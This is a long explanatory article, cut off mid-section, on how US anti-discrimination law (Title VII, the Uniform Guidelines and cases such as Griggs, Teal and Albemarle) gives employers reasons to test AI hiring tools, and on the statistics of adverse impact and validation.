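# How anti-discrimination law works as a testing regime for AI hiring tools

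## How a ban on discrimination becomes a reason to test

Employers in the United States increasingly use artificial intelligence to decide which job applicants a human recruiter will see. No general federal statute requires employers to test this software before using it, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives them a legal reason to do so. Title VII is the main federal law against employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for the effects of a hiring method even if it did not intend to discriminate, and it cannot know those effects without measuring them.

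### What the tools do

The simplest tools read résumés. A parser pulls out schools, job titles and dates, and a second program ranks the applicants. Older products rank by counting keywords, and newer ones use a learned measure of how well a résumé matches the job posting. Some products also search an employer's files of past applicants for people who might fit a new opening.

Other tools deal with applicants directly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, lists several in its 2023 guidance document *Select Issues*, including chatbots that reject candidates who lack a set qualification, video software that evaluates facial expressions and speech patterns, and games or tests that produce a "job fit" score. The vendors that make or run these tools have since built large language models into many of them, and some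 products now hold a whole first interview by text or voice.

Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary with who is surveyed. SHRM, an association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for its *State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 27% said their organisations use AI in recruiting and 39% said they use it somewhere in HR. The second figure was 60% in the largest organisations and 33% in small ones. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a higher figure from a Resume Genius poll, in which 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring or recruiting. Part of the gap probably arises because a manager who drafts job adverts with a chatbot could truthfully answer yes.

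Neither headline figure isolates the legally relevant number, which is the share of employers that let software influence who advances. Bramwell describes the uses as mostly administrative and early-stage. But early-stage software can still determine an applicant's outcome, since a recruiter may never open a résumé that it ranked four-hundredth.

### Treatment and impact

Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination, both described by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer that programmed its software to rank women's résumés last would commit it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice excludes one protected group more than another, even if the employer didn't intend it to. The practice is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The EEOC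 gives the example of a physical agility test that screens out a disproportionate number of women.

Most of the worry about AI hiring tools concerns disparate impact. A model trained on the résumés of past hires may favour a hobby, a phrase or an unbroken work history that is more common among men. Nobody chose that result, and perhaps nobody at the employer or the vendor knows about it.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

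The Supreme Court first read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The facts in the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, resemble a careless software purchase.

Duke Power ran a generating plant at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four other departments. Since 1955 it had required a high school education to start in any of those four. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to score satisfactorily on two aptitude tests. That September it began letting existing employees without a diploma move to the better "inside" jobs if they passed two commercial tests. One was the Wonderlic, meant as a test of general intelligence,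 and the other was the Bennett, which covered mechanical comprehension. The company set its pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Both requirements disqualified Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. He had no figures for the tests from the plant, so he cited another EEOC case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a battery that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

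The Court of Appeals had found no discriminatory purpose and therefore no violation. Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, did not overturn the finding about purpose. Duke Power had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But he held that a practice that shut out Black workers and had no demonstrated connection with the job was unlawful even if the employer meant well. Duke Power could show no connection. A vice president testified that the company had adopted the requirements because it judged that they would generally improve the workforce. Nobody had meaningfully studied whether they predicted performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule were still doing satisfactory work and winning promotions.

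Duke Power also argued that its two purchased tests were lawful because Title VII expressly permits a "professionally developed ability test". The Court instead agreed with the EEOC's 1966 position that expert authorship alone does not justify using a test. Burger wrote that any test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An employer that buys a well-regarded screening product and uses it without studying its own jobs is in much the same position as Duke Power, although that case also involved a history of open segregation.

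### The three steps of a claim

*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court lightened that burden. The employer had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers then had to persuade the court to reject it. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also added disparate impact to the text of Title VII, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k).

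Even the doctrine's opponents agree on the sequence that resulted. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes it, although this Justice Department opinion (the "OLC opinion") argues that the EEOC's use of disparate impact is unconstitutional.

1. The person complaining must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact.
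2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Lawyers shorten this defence to "business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's need and excludes fewer members of the affected group, which the employer refuses to adopt.

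The statute defines "demonstrate" as carrying both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. An employer therefore loses on business necessity if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The words "particular employment practice" protect employers because an applicant has to show more than a lopsided workforce. If a company uses a résumé ranker, then a chatbot, then a scored video, the applicant has to show which of them excluded people. The exception is when the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis, in which case the Act treats the whole process as one practice.

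Congress left "job related" and "business necessity" undefined. In 2023 the EEOC told employers that they could meet the standard by showing that a procedure was necessary to safe and efficient performance of the job. Under the OLC opinion, almost any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose would pass, so employers would need less evidence to defend their practices.

### The Uniform Guidelines

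Employers who want to know what evidence is enough usually turn to the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The EEOC adopted them jointly with the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice so that the federal government would apply one set of principles to itself and to other employers.

The Uniform Guidelines cover "selection procedures", meaning any test, score, filter or other measure used as a basis for an employment decision, including hiring, promotion, demotion and retention. They apply to discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group, but not to the separate federal laws on age and disability. They also exclude recruitment, which is an awkward line to draw with modern software. A program that ranks job applicants is clearly a selection procedure, while one that searches old applications and suggests whom to invite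 looks like recruitment, even though never being suggested has much the same result as being ranked low. Title VII itself covers recruitment along with every other employment practice.

Under their central rule, agencies will treat a procedure that has an adverse impact, meaning a measured gap in outcomes between groups, as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can otherwise justify its use under federal law. Validating a procedure means gathering evidence that it measures or predicts performance in the job. An employer need not conduct a validity study if there is no adverse impact.

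The record-keeping provisions follow from that rule. An employer with more than 100 employees should:

- keep records, job by job, that reveal the impact of its selection process by sex, race and ethnic group;
- check for adverse impact at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or the relevant workforce;
- if the whole process has an adverse impact, find out which components cause it, and hold evidence of validity for each of those.

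Smaller employers need only keep yearly counts of applicants, hires, promotions and terminations, and a record of the procedures they used. An employer with a very large number of applicants may keep the impact data for only a sample of them.

The Uniform Guidelines are guidance, not a statute. Richard Fischer, a former director of testing at the Labor Department office that polices federal contractors, told SHRM in 2020 that they bound only those contractors and were "simply guidelines" for everyone else. But courts routinely refer to them when someone challenges a test. They were still in effect in June 2026, when the OLC issued its opinion that they were unlawful in important respects. The federal government plans to rescind them.

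### Why a careful employer tests anyway

None of this requires employers to test their hiring tools. According to Fischer, using a test without validating it is poor practice but legal, and an employer needs evidence of validity only to answer a discrimination claim. The pressure to test comes from how such a claim proceeds.

An employer that buys a résumé ranker and interviews the top fifth of applicants does not yet know whether it has a legal problem. That depends first on the selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who pass. Agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer cannot work out these rates from the software's design, because a program that never sees race or sex can still use information that correlates with them. After *Griggs*, it cannot rely on its good intentions either. The software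 has probably logged every score, and an applicant whose lawsuit survives its early stages can demand the log and hire a statistician to analyze it. The applicant may then learn the extent of the employer's legal exposure before the employer does.

If the numbers show a disparity between groups, the employer has to prove that the scores are related to the job. Fischer pointed out that nothing in Title VII or the Uniform Guidelines stops an employer from waiting until after a complaint to do the validity study. He also warned that courts tend to be suspicious of such studies, and that the results may not support the employer. By the time a complaint arrives, the employer may have used the tool on thousands of people.

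An employer that discovers a gap late also risks breaking the law by correcting it. In *Ricci*, as the Office of Legal Counsel recounts it, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. An employer that finds a gap while it is still choosing or adjusting a tool has far more freedom. It can generally modify the tool or buy another, as the EEOC advised in 2023, without taking a result away from anyone.

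The law therefore gives employers a reason to test early, but for differences in pass rates between groups rather than for whether the tool identifies good workers. A program that picked résumés at random would be useless for hiring, but over enough applicants it would pass every group at about the same rate, leaving no grounds for a disparate-impact claim. Employers legally need evidence that a tool works only after someone shows that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. Many may have little such evidence. In the SHRM survey, 56% of respondents said they did not formally measure whether their spending on AI had paid off.

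### The EEOC's 2023 guidance and its removal

The EEOC applied this framework to algorithms in *Select Issues*, issued on 18 May 2023. In the agency's reading, an algorithmic tool counts as a selection procedure when an employer uses it to "make or inform" a decision, so leaving the final choice to a recruiter does not take the tool outside the rules. Employers could check such a tool for adverse impact as they would a paper test. The EEOC included combinations of traits, giving Asian women as its example.

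The EEOC also told employers that in many cases they would be responsible for a vendor's tool, and that they might want to ask the vendor whether it had checked for lower selection rates in any protected group. It encouraged them to examine their own practices "on an ongoing basis". The document did not discuss how to show that an algorithm is job related, and a separate document from May 2022 covered disability. The guidance was not binding, and the EEOC described it as applying existing principles, not as setting new policy.

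The EEOC's 2023 document stayed online for about twenty months. On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review policies they had adopted under President Biden's AI order, and the following Monday the EEOC took its AI documents offline, according to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025). *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Cooley, lists both the 2022 and 2023 documents among the material removed, along with Labor Department guidance that had told federal contractors to monitor their AI systems for adverse impact.

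The lawyers Cullen interviewed advised employers to carry on as before. Management-side lawyers have some interest in telling clients to keep paying for compliance, but they were right about the law. The guidance had created no rules, so applicants could still sue under Title VII after it disappeared. But employers had lost a source of advice. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Cullen that businesses rely on such informal guidance where courts have not yet ruled, and courts had mostly not ruled on AI in hiring.

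### The employer who never counts

However, the prospect of a claim leads an employer to test only if it expects one, and claims about hiring software are hard to start. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. She may not know that software ranked her, and she cannot see how it ranked everyone else. If the employer has never calculated its selection rates, there is no report for an employee to leak or an investigator to request.

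However, counting creates records, and so does looking for a better test. Fischer recalled a 2005 case against Ford over a written apprenticeship exam that had an adverse impact on Black candidates. Ford produced acceptable evidence that the exam was valid, but the EEOC pointed to an alternative exam that Ford had developed and decided not to use. According to Fischer, that gave the agency what it needed. He concluded that investigating alternatives arguably "can only hurt an employer". That goes too far, since an employer that finds a better test can adopt it, and Ford's trouble came from not using one it had already developed. But a cautious legal department could easily reach the same conclusion.

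The Uniform Guidelines address part of the problem by allowing enforcement agencies to infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no impact data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest. But this sanction depends on the agencies enforcing it. TechTarget reported in early 2025 that the EEOC had taken no major enforcement action over AI hiring tools, despite its warnings. The agency has since eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists who build such cases, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

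That leaves private lawsuits as the source of most of the federal pressure, which falls unevenly on employers. A company that hires ten people a year makes too few decisions for a claimant to prove much. A company that screens hundreds of thousands of applicants with a single product is a far more attractive target, and at that scale even a modest gap between groups will be clear in the data.

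## Measuring whether a tool excludes a group

Employment lawyers separately measure how large a gap in selection rates is and whether chance could explain it. They usually use the four-fifths rule to measure size, and courts use standard tests of statistical significance to assess chance. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same tool, and both depend on whom the employer counts and at which step of hiring.

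### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a job, and a résumé ranker advances 60 men and 24 women. The selection rate is 50% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60.

The four-fifths rule comes from section 1607.4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines. Under the EEOC's 2024 text, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as "evidence of adverse impact" if it is "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is above four-fifths.

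The same paragraph allows exceptions to the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged applicants from one group more than others. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicant pool unusual. The agencies wrote in 1979 that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition", and the federal appeals judge Kayatta quoted them in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014).

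### Ruling out chance

A tool that treats two groups identically will still seldom pass them at exactly the same rate. Courts therefore ask how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if both groups really had the same chance of passing. For two selection rates, the standard calculation is the two-proportion z-test:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

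Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap, so $z$ is the observed gap as a multiple of that size. Courts call these multiples standard deviations. If the groups had equal chances, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Most federal courts have settled on that 5% threshold, according to Kayatta, although the Supreme Court once referred more loosely to "two or three standard deviations".

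In the example, 84 of the 200 applicants advanced, so $p$ is 0.42 and the denominator is about 0.071. The gap of 0.20 gives a $z$ of about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 200. Both measures are evidence against the ranker, but they can disagree when the number of applicants is very small or very large.

| Applicants advanced | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
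|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 120 against 24 of 80 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 5 of 10 against 3 of 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 25,000 of 50,000 against 24,250 of 50,000 | 50.0% and 48.5% | 0.97 | 4.7 |

With ten applicants in each group, the ratio is still 0.60, but the gap is only two people. By the z-test, chance would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. Fisher's exact test, which analysts prefer for small numbers, gives about 65%. The four-fifths rule often gives false alarms at this scale. If a tool gave every applicant a 40% chance of advancing, and ten people from each group applied, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about two times in three. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also gives reasons for caution in using the rule.

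With 100,000 applicants the difficulty is reversed. The gap of 1.5 percentage points, or 750 people, easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about twice in a million tries. If 5,000 people from each group had applied and passed at the same rates, $z$ would have been 1.5, below the usual threshold, even though the tool was the same. A high $z$ is evidence that a gap is real and will probably persist, but it is a poor guide to the gap's size, and a low $z$ may mean only that few people applied.

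### When the measures conflict

In *Jones*, a court had to choose between the impact ratio and statistical significance. The Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives with hair types common among Black people. About 98.7% of tests on Black employees and 99.7% of tests on white employees were negative, so the impact ratio for passing was 0.99, but the difference was more than seven standard deviations.

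The department argued that a gap must be large as well as real, and that the four-fifths rule should measure its size. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Boston, disagreed. Kayatta imagined a police force that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. The force satisfies the four-fifths rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs. But it would violate the rule if it gave raises to 12 white officers and three Black ones. He also knew of no accepted way to measure practical importance, which depends on what people lose. For example, being fired as a drug user is worse than losing a few points on one part of a promotion exam.

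Not everyone accepts that statistical significance is enough. The Uniform Guidelines treat practical significance as relevant too. In 1991, the federal appeals court in New York found no disparate impact in a gap that was statistically significant but small. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argues for requiring practical significance.

Kayatta thought the danger of lawsuits over trivial gaps was limited, partly because proving that a small gap is statistically significant takes a large sample, which is often unavailable. Most police departments lack samples that large, but hiring software routinely produces them. An employer with 100,000 applicants can expect a statistically significant gap from almost any tool, since few real screening criteria pass two groups at exactly the same rate. Under the First Circuit's approach, a claimant could then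 make the employer justify the tool, however small the gap.

Kayatta's other safeguard is stronger. A claimant who proposes a less discriminatory alternative must show, with equal statistical confidence, that it would have a smaller impact, which is harder when the original gap is small. But the safeguard helps only an employer that has already proved its tool is job related.

### The same scores with a different cutoff

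Many AI hiring tools score applicants, and someone then sets the passing score. That decision can change the impact ratio more than anything in the software. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. "Standard deviation" here means the spread of individual scores, unlike in the z-test.

| Cutoff, relative to the higher group's average | Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Impact ratio |
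|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations below | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.90 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The applicants and their scores are identical in all three rows. Under these assumptions, the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule only if the cutoff is low enough to pass about 81% of the higher-scoring group. So a tool that would expose a selective employer to a lawsuit may cause no apparent problem for an employer with many openings.

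Counting rejections reverses the pattern. At the lowest cutoff, the tool rejects 15.9% of the lower-scoring group, more than twice the other group's 6.7%. At the highest cutoff, the rejection rates are nearly the same, at 97.7% and 93.3%. The usual reading of the rule compares pass rates, but Kayatta pointed out that the regulation does not settle which rate to use when an employer fires people or excludes them for something like a criminal record.

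Boston's exams for police sergeants, described in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), fit the pattern in the table. The city promoted people strictly in order of their scores. In 2005 it promoted 9 of 224 Black and Hispanic candidates and 57 of 401 others, an impact ratio of 0.28. In 2008 it promoted 1 of 213 Black and Hispanic candidates and 25 of 291 others, a ratio of 0.05. The gap in average scores hardly changed, from 6.4 points to 6.6, but the city promoted about 11% of all candidates in 2005 and only 5% in 2008. One more Black or Hispanic promotion in 2008 would have roughly doubled that year's ratio.

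An impact ratio describes how one employer uses a tool, so a vendor can't promise another employer the same ratio. New York City's audit rule avoids the choice of cutoff by counting how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty learns little from that.

### One step or the whole process

An employer that uses several screening steps can measure each of them or only the final result, which lawyers call the "bottom line". Under section 1607.4(C) of the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies will usually not expect the employer to examine the separate steps if the whole process for a job has no adverse impact.

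The Supreme Court took a different view of private claims in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which FindLaw reproduces. Connecticut required employees seeking permanent supervisor jobs in its welfare department to pass a written exam. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, which was about 68% of the pass rate for the 259 white candidates. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees failed and were excluded from consideration. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white candidates (13.5%), using what the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme. It argued that it couldn't have discriminated, because Black candidates had done better overall.

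The Court ruled 5–4 for the four employees. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that blocks a Black employee with an unjustified test cannot defend itself by pointing to other Black employees it promoted. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that a disparate-impact claim compares groups, so claimants who rely on group figures for one step should also be held to the group figures for the whole process.

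Connecticut offset one gap by opening another, which is a problem with Powell's appealing logic of relying on the final result. By the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule, the state's promotions had an adverse impact on white candidates, whose impact ratio was 0.59, although $z$ was only about 1.7. An employer that uses a skewed résumé ranker and tells its recruiters to offset the skew later would do the same, and would also risk a claim of intentional discrimination. *Teal* concerned a strict pass-fail barrier, however, so its application to a score that a recruiter weighs along with other information is less clear.

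Measuring only the separate steps can mislead too. Suppose a ranker, a chatbot and a scored video each pass women at 85% of the men's rate. Each product satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.61, so women get through the whole process at 61% of the men's rate. An employer that collects a report from each vendor would miss this unless it also compared pass rates for the whole process.

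### Whose applicants to count

A vendor with many customers, such as Workday, can combine their data into one very large sample. The Uniform Guidelines allow some use of such data. If an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider the procedure's impact over a longer period, or its impact elsewhere when used in the same way and in similar circumstances.

Pooling can also hide a gap that exists at every employer in the pool. Suppose a selective employer advances 10% of men and 7% of women, while a less selective one advances 50% of men and 35% of women. The impact ratio is 0.70 at both. If 600 men and 400 women apply to the selective employer, and 400 men and 600 women apply to the other, the combined rates are 26.0% for men and 23.8% for women. The pooled ratio is 0.92 because a larger share of the women than of the men applied to the less selective employer.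 Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has.

Under the EEOC's 2023 guidance, according to JD Supra's summary, an employer can be liable for a tool's effect on its own applicants even if the vendor has evidence of no adverse impact elsewhere. New York City's law allows bias audits to pool data from several employers. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 audits published under that law for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

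Pooled data can also violate the z-test's assumption that results are independent. One person may apply to 40 employers through the same product and get a similar score each time, so 40 rejections may provide little more information than one. Boston raised a similar objection in *Jones* because it had tested many of the same officers year after year, but it did not develop the argument enough for the court to weigh it.

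Even within one company, the number of applicants depends on how "applicant" is defined. FindLaw's *Defining an "Applicant" in the High Tech World* (2004) quotes the agencies' 1979 answer that it "depends upon the user's recruitment and selection procedures". This became hard to apply once people could send a résumé to hundreds of companies in an evening. In 2004 the EEOC and its partner agencies proposed a narrower test for online recruiting. A person would be an applicant if the employer had acted to fill a particular position, and the person had followed its standard application procedure and shown interest in that position. Under such a test, someone whose old résumé is in a database that the software searches may never be counted.

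Whether a tool appears to exclude a group can depend on who counts as an applicant. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women start an application that includes a timed game, and 90 men and 60 women finish it. The tool then advances 45 men and 30 women. If only those who finished count as applicants, both selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. If everyone who started counts, the rates are 45% for men and 30% for women, and the ratio is 0.67. The exception in section 1607.4(D) for employers that discourage one group more than others may cover a case like this, but only if someone has recorded who gave up.

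### Groups defined by two traits

A tool can treat men and women almost equally, and Black and white applicants almost equally, while excluding Black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool advances 55 white women, 55 Black men, 45 white men and 35 Black women. Women advance at 90% of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 90% of the white rate. But Black women advance at only 64% of the rate for white women or Black men, and the $z$ for that difference is about 2.8.

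The agencies' 1979 *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines did not require employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That assumption was reasonable for a written exam with one pass mark, but it is less safe for a model that combines hundreds of résumé features, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others.

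The EEOC's 2023 guidance included combinations of traits, but JD Supra notes that it did not explain which group to compare them with. In the example, Black women's ratio is 0.64 against the most successful groups and 0.68 against everyone else combined. The choice of comparison group can matter more when the groups are small. Splitting applicants by both race and sex also multiplies the number of comparisons, and some will show a disparity by chance. One group will always have the highest rate, even if only by luck, and every other group's ratio depends on that rate.

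### Missing and inferred data

All of this assumes that the employer knows each applicant's race and sex, but many applicants decline to give them. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor reported missing race or sex data for some applicants, and in several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants who give no demographic information could affect a group's selection rate. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between $s/(a+x)$ and $(s+x)/(a+x)$. The lower limit applies if all $x$ applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and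 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, while 20 more applicants do not state their sex. The women's ratio could then be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.08.

Under these assumptions, 70% of the audits' impact ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The results also often omit Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants, because New York lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

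Analysts can fill in missing demographic data by inferring sex from first names, or race from surnames and addresses. Errors in these guesses tend to make the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool advances 50% of one group and 39% of another of equal size, a ratio of 0.78. If the analyst misclassifies 20% of each group, regardless of who advanced, the measured rates become 47.8% and 41.2%. The ratio rises to 0.86, and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

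Good records would make such guesses unnecessary. In July 2026, the EEOC moved to end its yearly workforce reports (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026), but those reports are separate from the applicant records that the Uniform Guidelines call for. Federal approval for the applicant records runs until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

### From rule of thumb to software metric

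Engineers who check a model for bias usually learn the four-fifths rule without these complications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) trace this to a 2015 computer-science paper that defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if the rate of good outcomes for one group was at most 0.8 times the rate for the majority group. The metric then spread through fairness software under the legal doctrine's name.

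Watkins and colleagues identify several ways the metric departs from the regulation. The regulation describes what agencies will generally regard as evidence in employment cases, while the metric defines discrimination for any decision. The metric also reduces several racial groups to two, and it divides by the majority's rate instead of the highest rate, which changes the result whenever a minority group has the highest rate. New York's auditors have had similar trouble with the denominator. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

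Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. The hiring-software company pymetrics, which made one of the six, described 0.80 in its documentation as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied the same threshold to error rates, which the four-fifths rule never covered. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn did not suggest the threshold, and its *Common fairness metrics* now discusses the four-fifths rule as an example of "very common misuse".

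The criticism of the metric is right, but some judges do rely on it, so Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call it irrelevant to a court's finding. According to the consulting firm Fulcrum (2013), a federal appeals court in *Howe v. City of Akron* (2013) upheld a finding of discrimination that rested on the four-fifths rule. Fulcrum thought more rigorous statistics pointed the other way.

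A crude but familiar measure also has practical advantages. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing and simple to calculate, despite its many ambiguities. A personnel manager can calculate it in a spreadsheet, and even Kayatta accepted it as a helpful guide for employers that don't want a fuller statistical study. People also look for a threshold when their software doesn't supply one. Watkins and colleagues mention a data scientist who found none in Fairlearn and borrowed the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposed rescission of the Uniform Guidelines, where the rule originated, to the White House for review. The rule may outlast the guidelines, because rescinding them would not remove the threshold from the toolkits.

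A rough screen does limited harm if a bad result prompts someone to investigate and a good one does not end the inquiry. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, object that the rule often flags practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do. They also expect that using such tests as a target while building a model will distort incentives and invite gaming. A vendor whose product scores 0.76 can reach 0.80 without making it any better at identifying who can do the job, either by lowering the cutoff in its demonstration data or by advancing a few rejected applicants at random.

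## Showing that a tool measures what the job needs

An employer whose hiring tool has an adverse impact usually tries to prove business necessity with a validation study. The rules for these studies date from the 1970s and fit some AI tools much better than others.

### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the employer lost even though it had a study to offer, unlike Duke Power in *Griggs*. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and until 1964 it had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers. Applicants for those jobs had to score 100 on the Beta Examination, a test of non-verbal intelligence, and 18 on the Wonderlic, one of the tests in *Griggs*. The company took its Wonderlic cutoff from a national norm and never checked it against its own jobs. Some white employees already in high-ranking jobs could not pass.

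Four months before trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill, designed a study and left plant officials to carry it out. They collected the test scores of 105 current employees, four of them Black, in ten job groups. Two supervisors ranked the people in each group without seeing the scores, and the psychologist checked whether the scores correlated with the rankings. Beta scores correlated significantly with the rankings in three groups. Scores on at least one of the Wonderlic's two forms did so in seven groups. The trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job related.

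The Supreme Court did not. Following the EEOC's guidelines of the time, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that an employer must show, by professionally acceptable methods, that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". He found four defects in the study:

- Albemarle used both tests for lines of work where the study had found no correlation. Nobody had analyzed the skills each job needed, so nobody could say whether a result for one job applied to another.
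- The supervisors had to decide who "did a better job", even when the people they compared did different jobs. Each supervisor could have had something different in mind.
- Most of the employees worked near the top of their line of work, but the company used the tests to screen people for entry.
- The employees were experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

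Stewart added that courts should examine with great care any study that an interested party runs just before trial.

He took the mix of significant and non-significant results as a sign that the jobs differed, but that inference was statistically weak. With about ten people in a group, an ordinary correlation has to reach roughly 0.63 to be significant, and few hiring tests predict performance that well. In groups this small, a test that worked equally well for every job could easily have produced mixed results too.

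Later courts have differed on how closely a test must relate to the job. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia required a transit police force to show that its running test measured the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The First Circuit required less of Boston in *Lopez*, upholding the sergeants' exam after the trial judge had found that the exam, combined with credit for education and experience, was "minimally valid". The OLC opinion would require even less of employers.

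### Three kinds of validity

The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence, which the EEOC defines in section 1607.16. A bank, for example, could offer such evidence to defend the software it uses to hire call-centre staff.

Evidence of criterion-related validity is data showing that the procedure predicts, or is significantly correlated with, important elements of work behaviour. The "criterion" is whatever the employer uses to measure success at work. For example, the bank might show that people who scored higher in its recorded interview later resolved more calls.

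A hiring procedure has content validity if data show that its content is representative of important aspects of the job. If the bank had applicants handle simulated calls, it could show content validity by comparing those calls with real ones.

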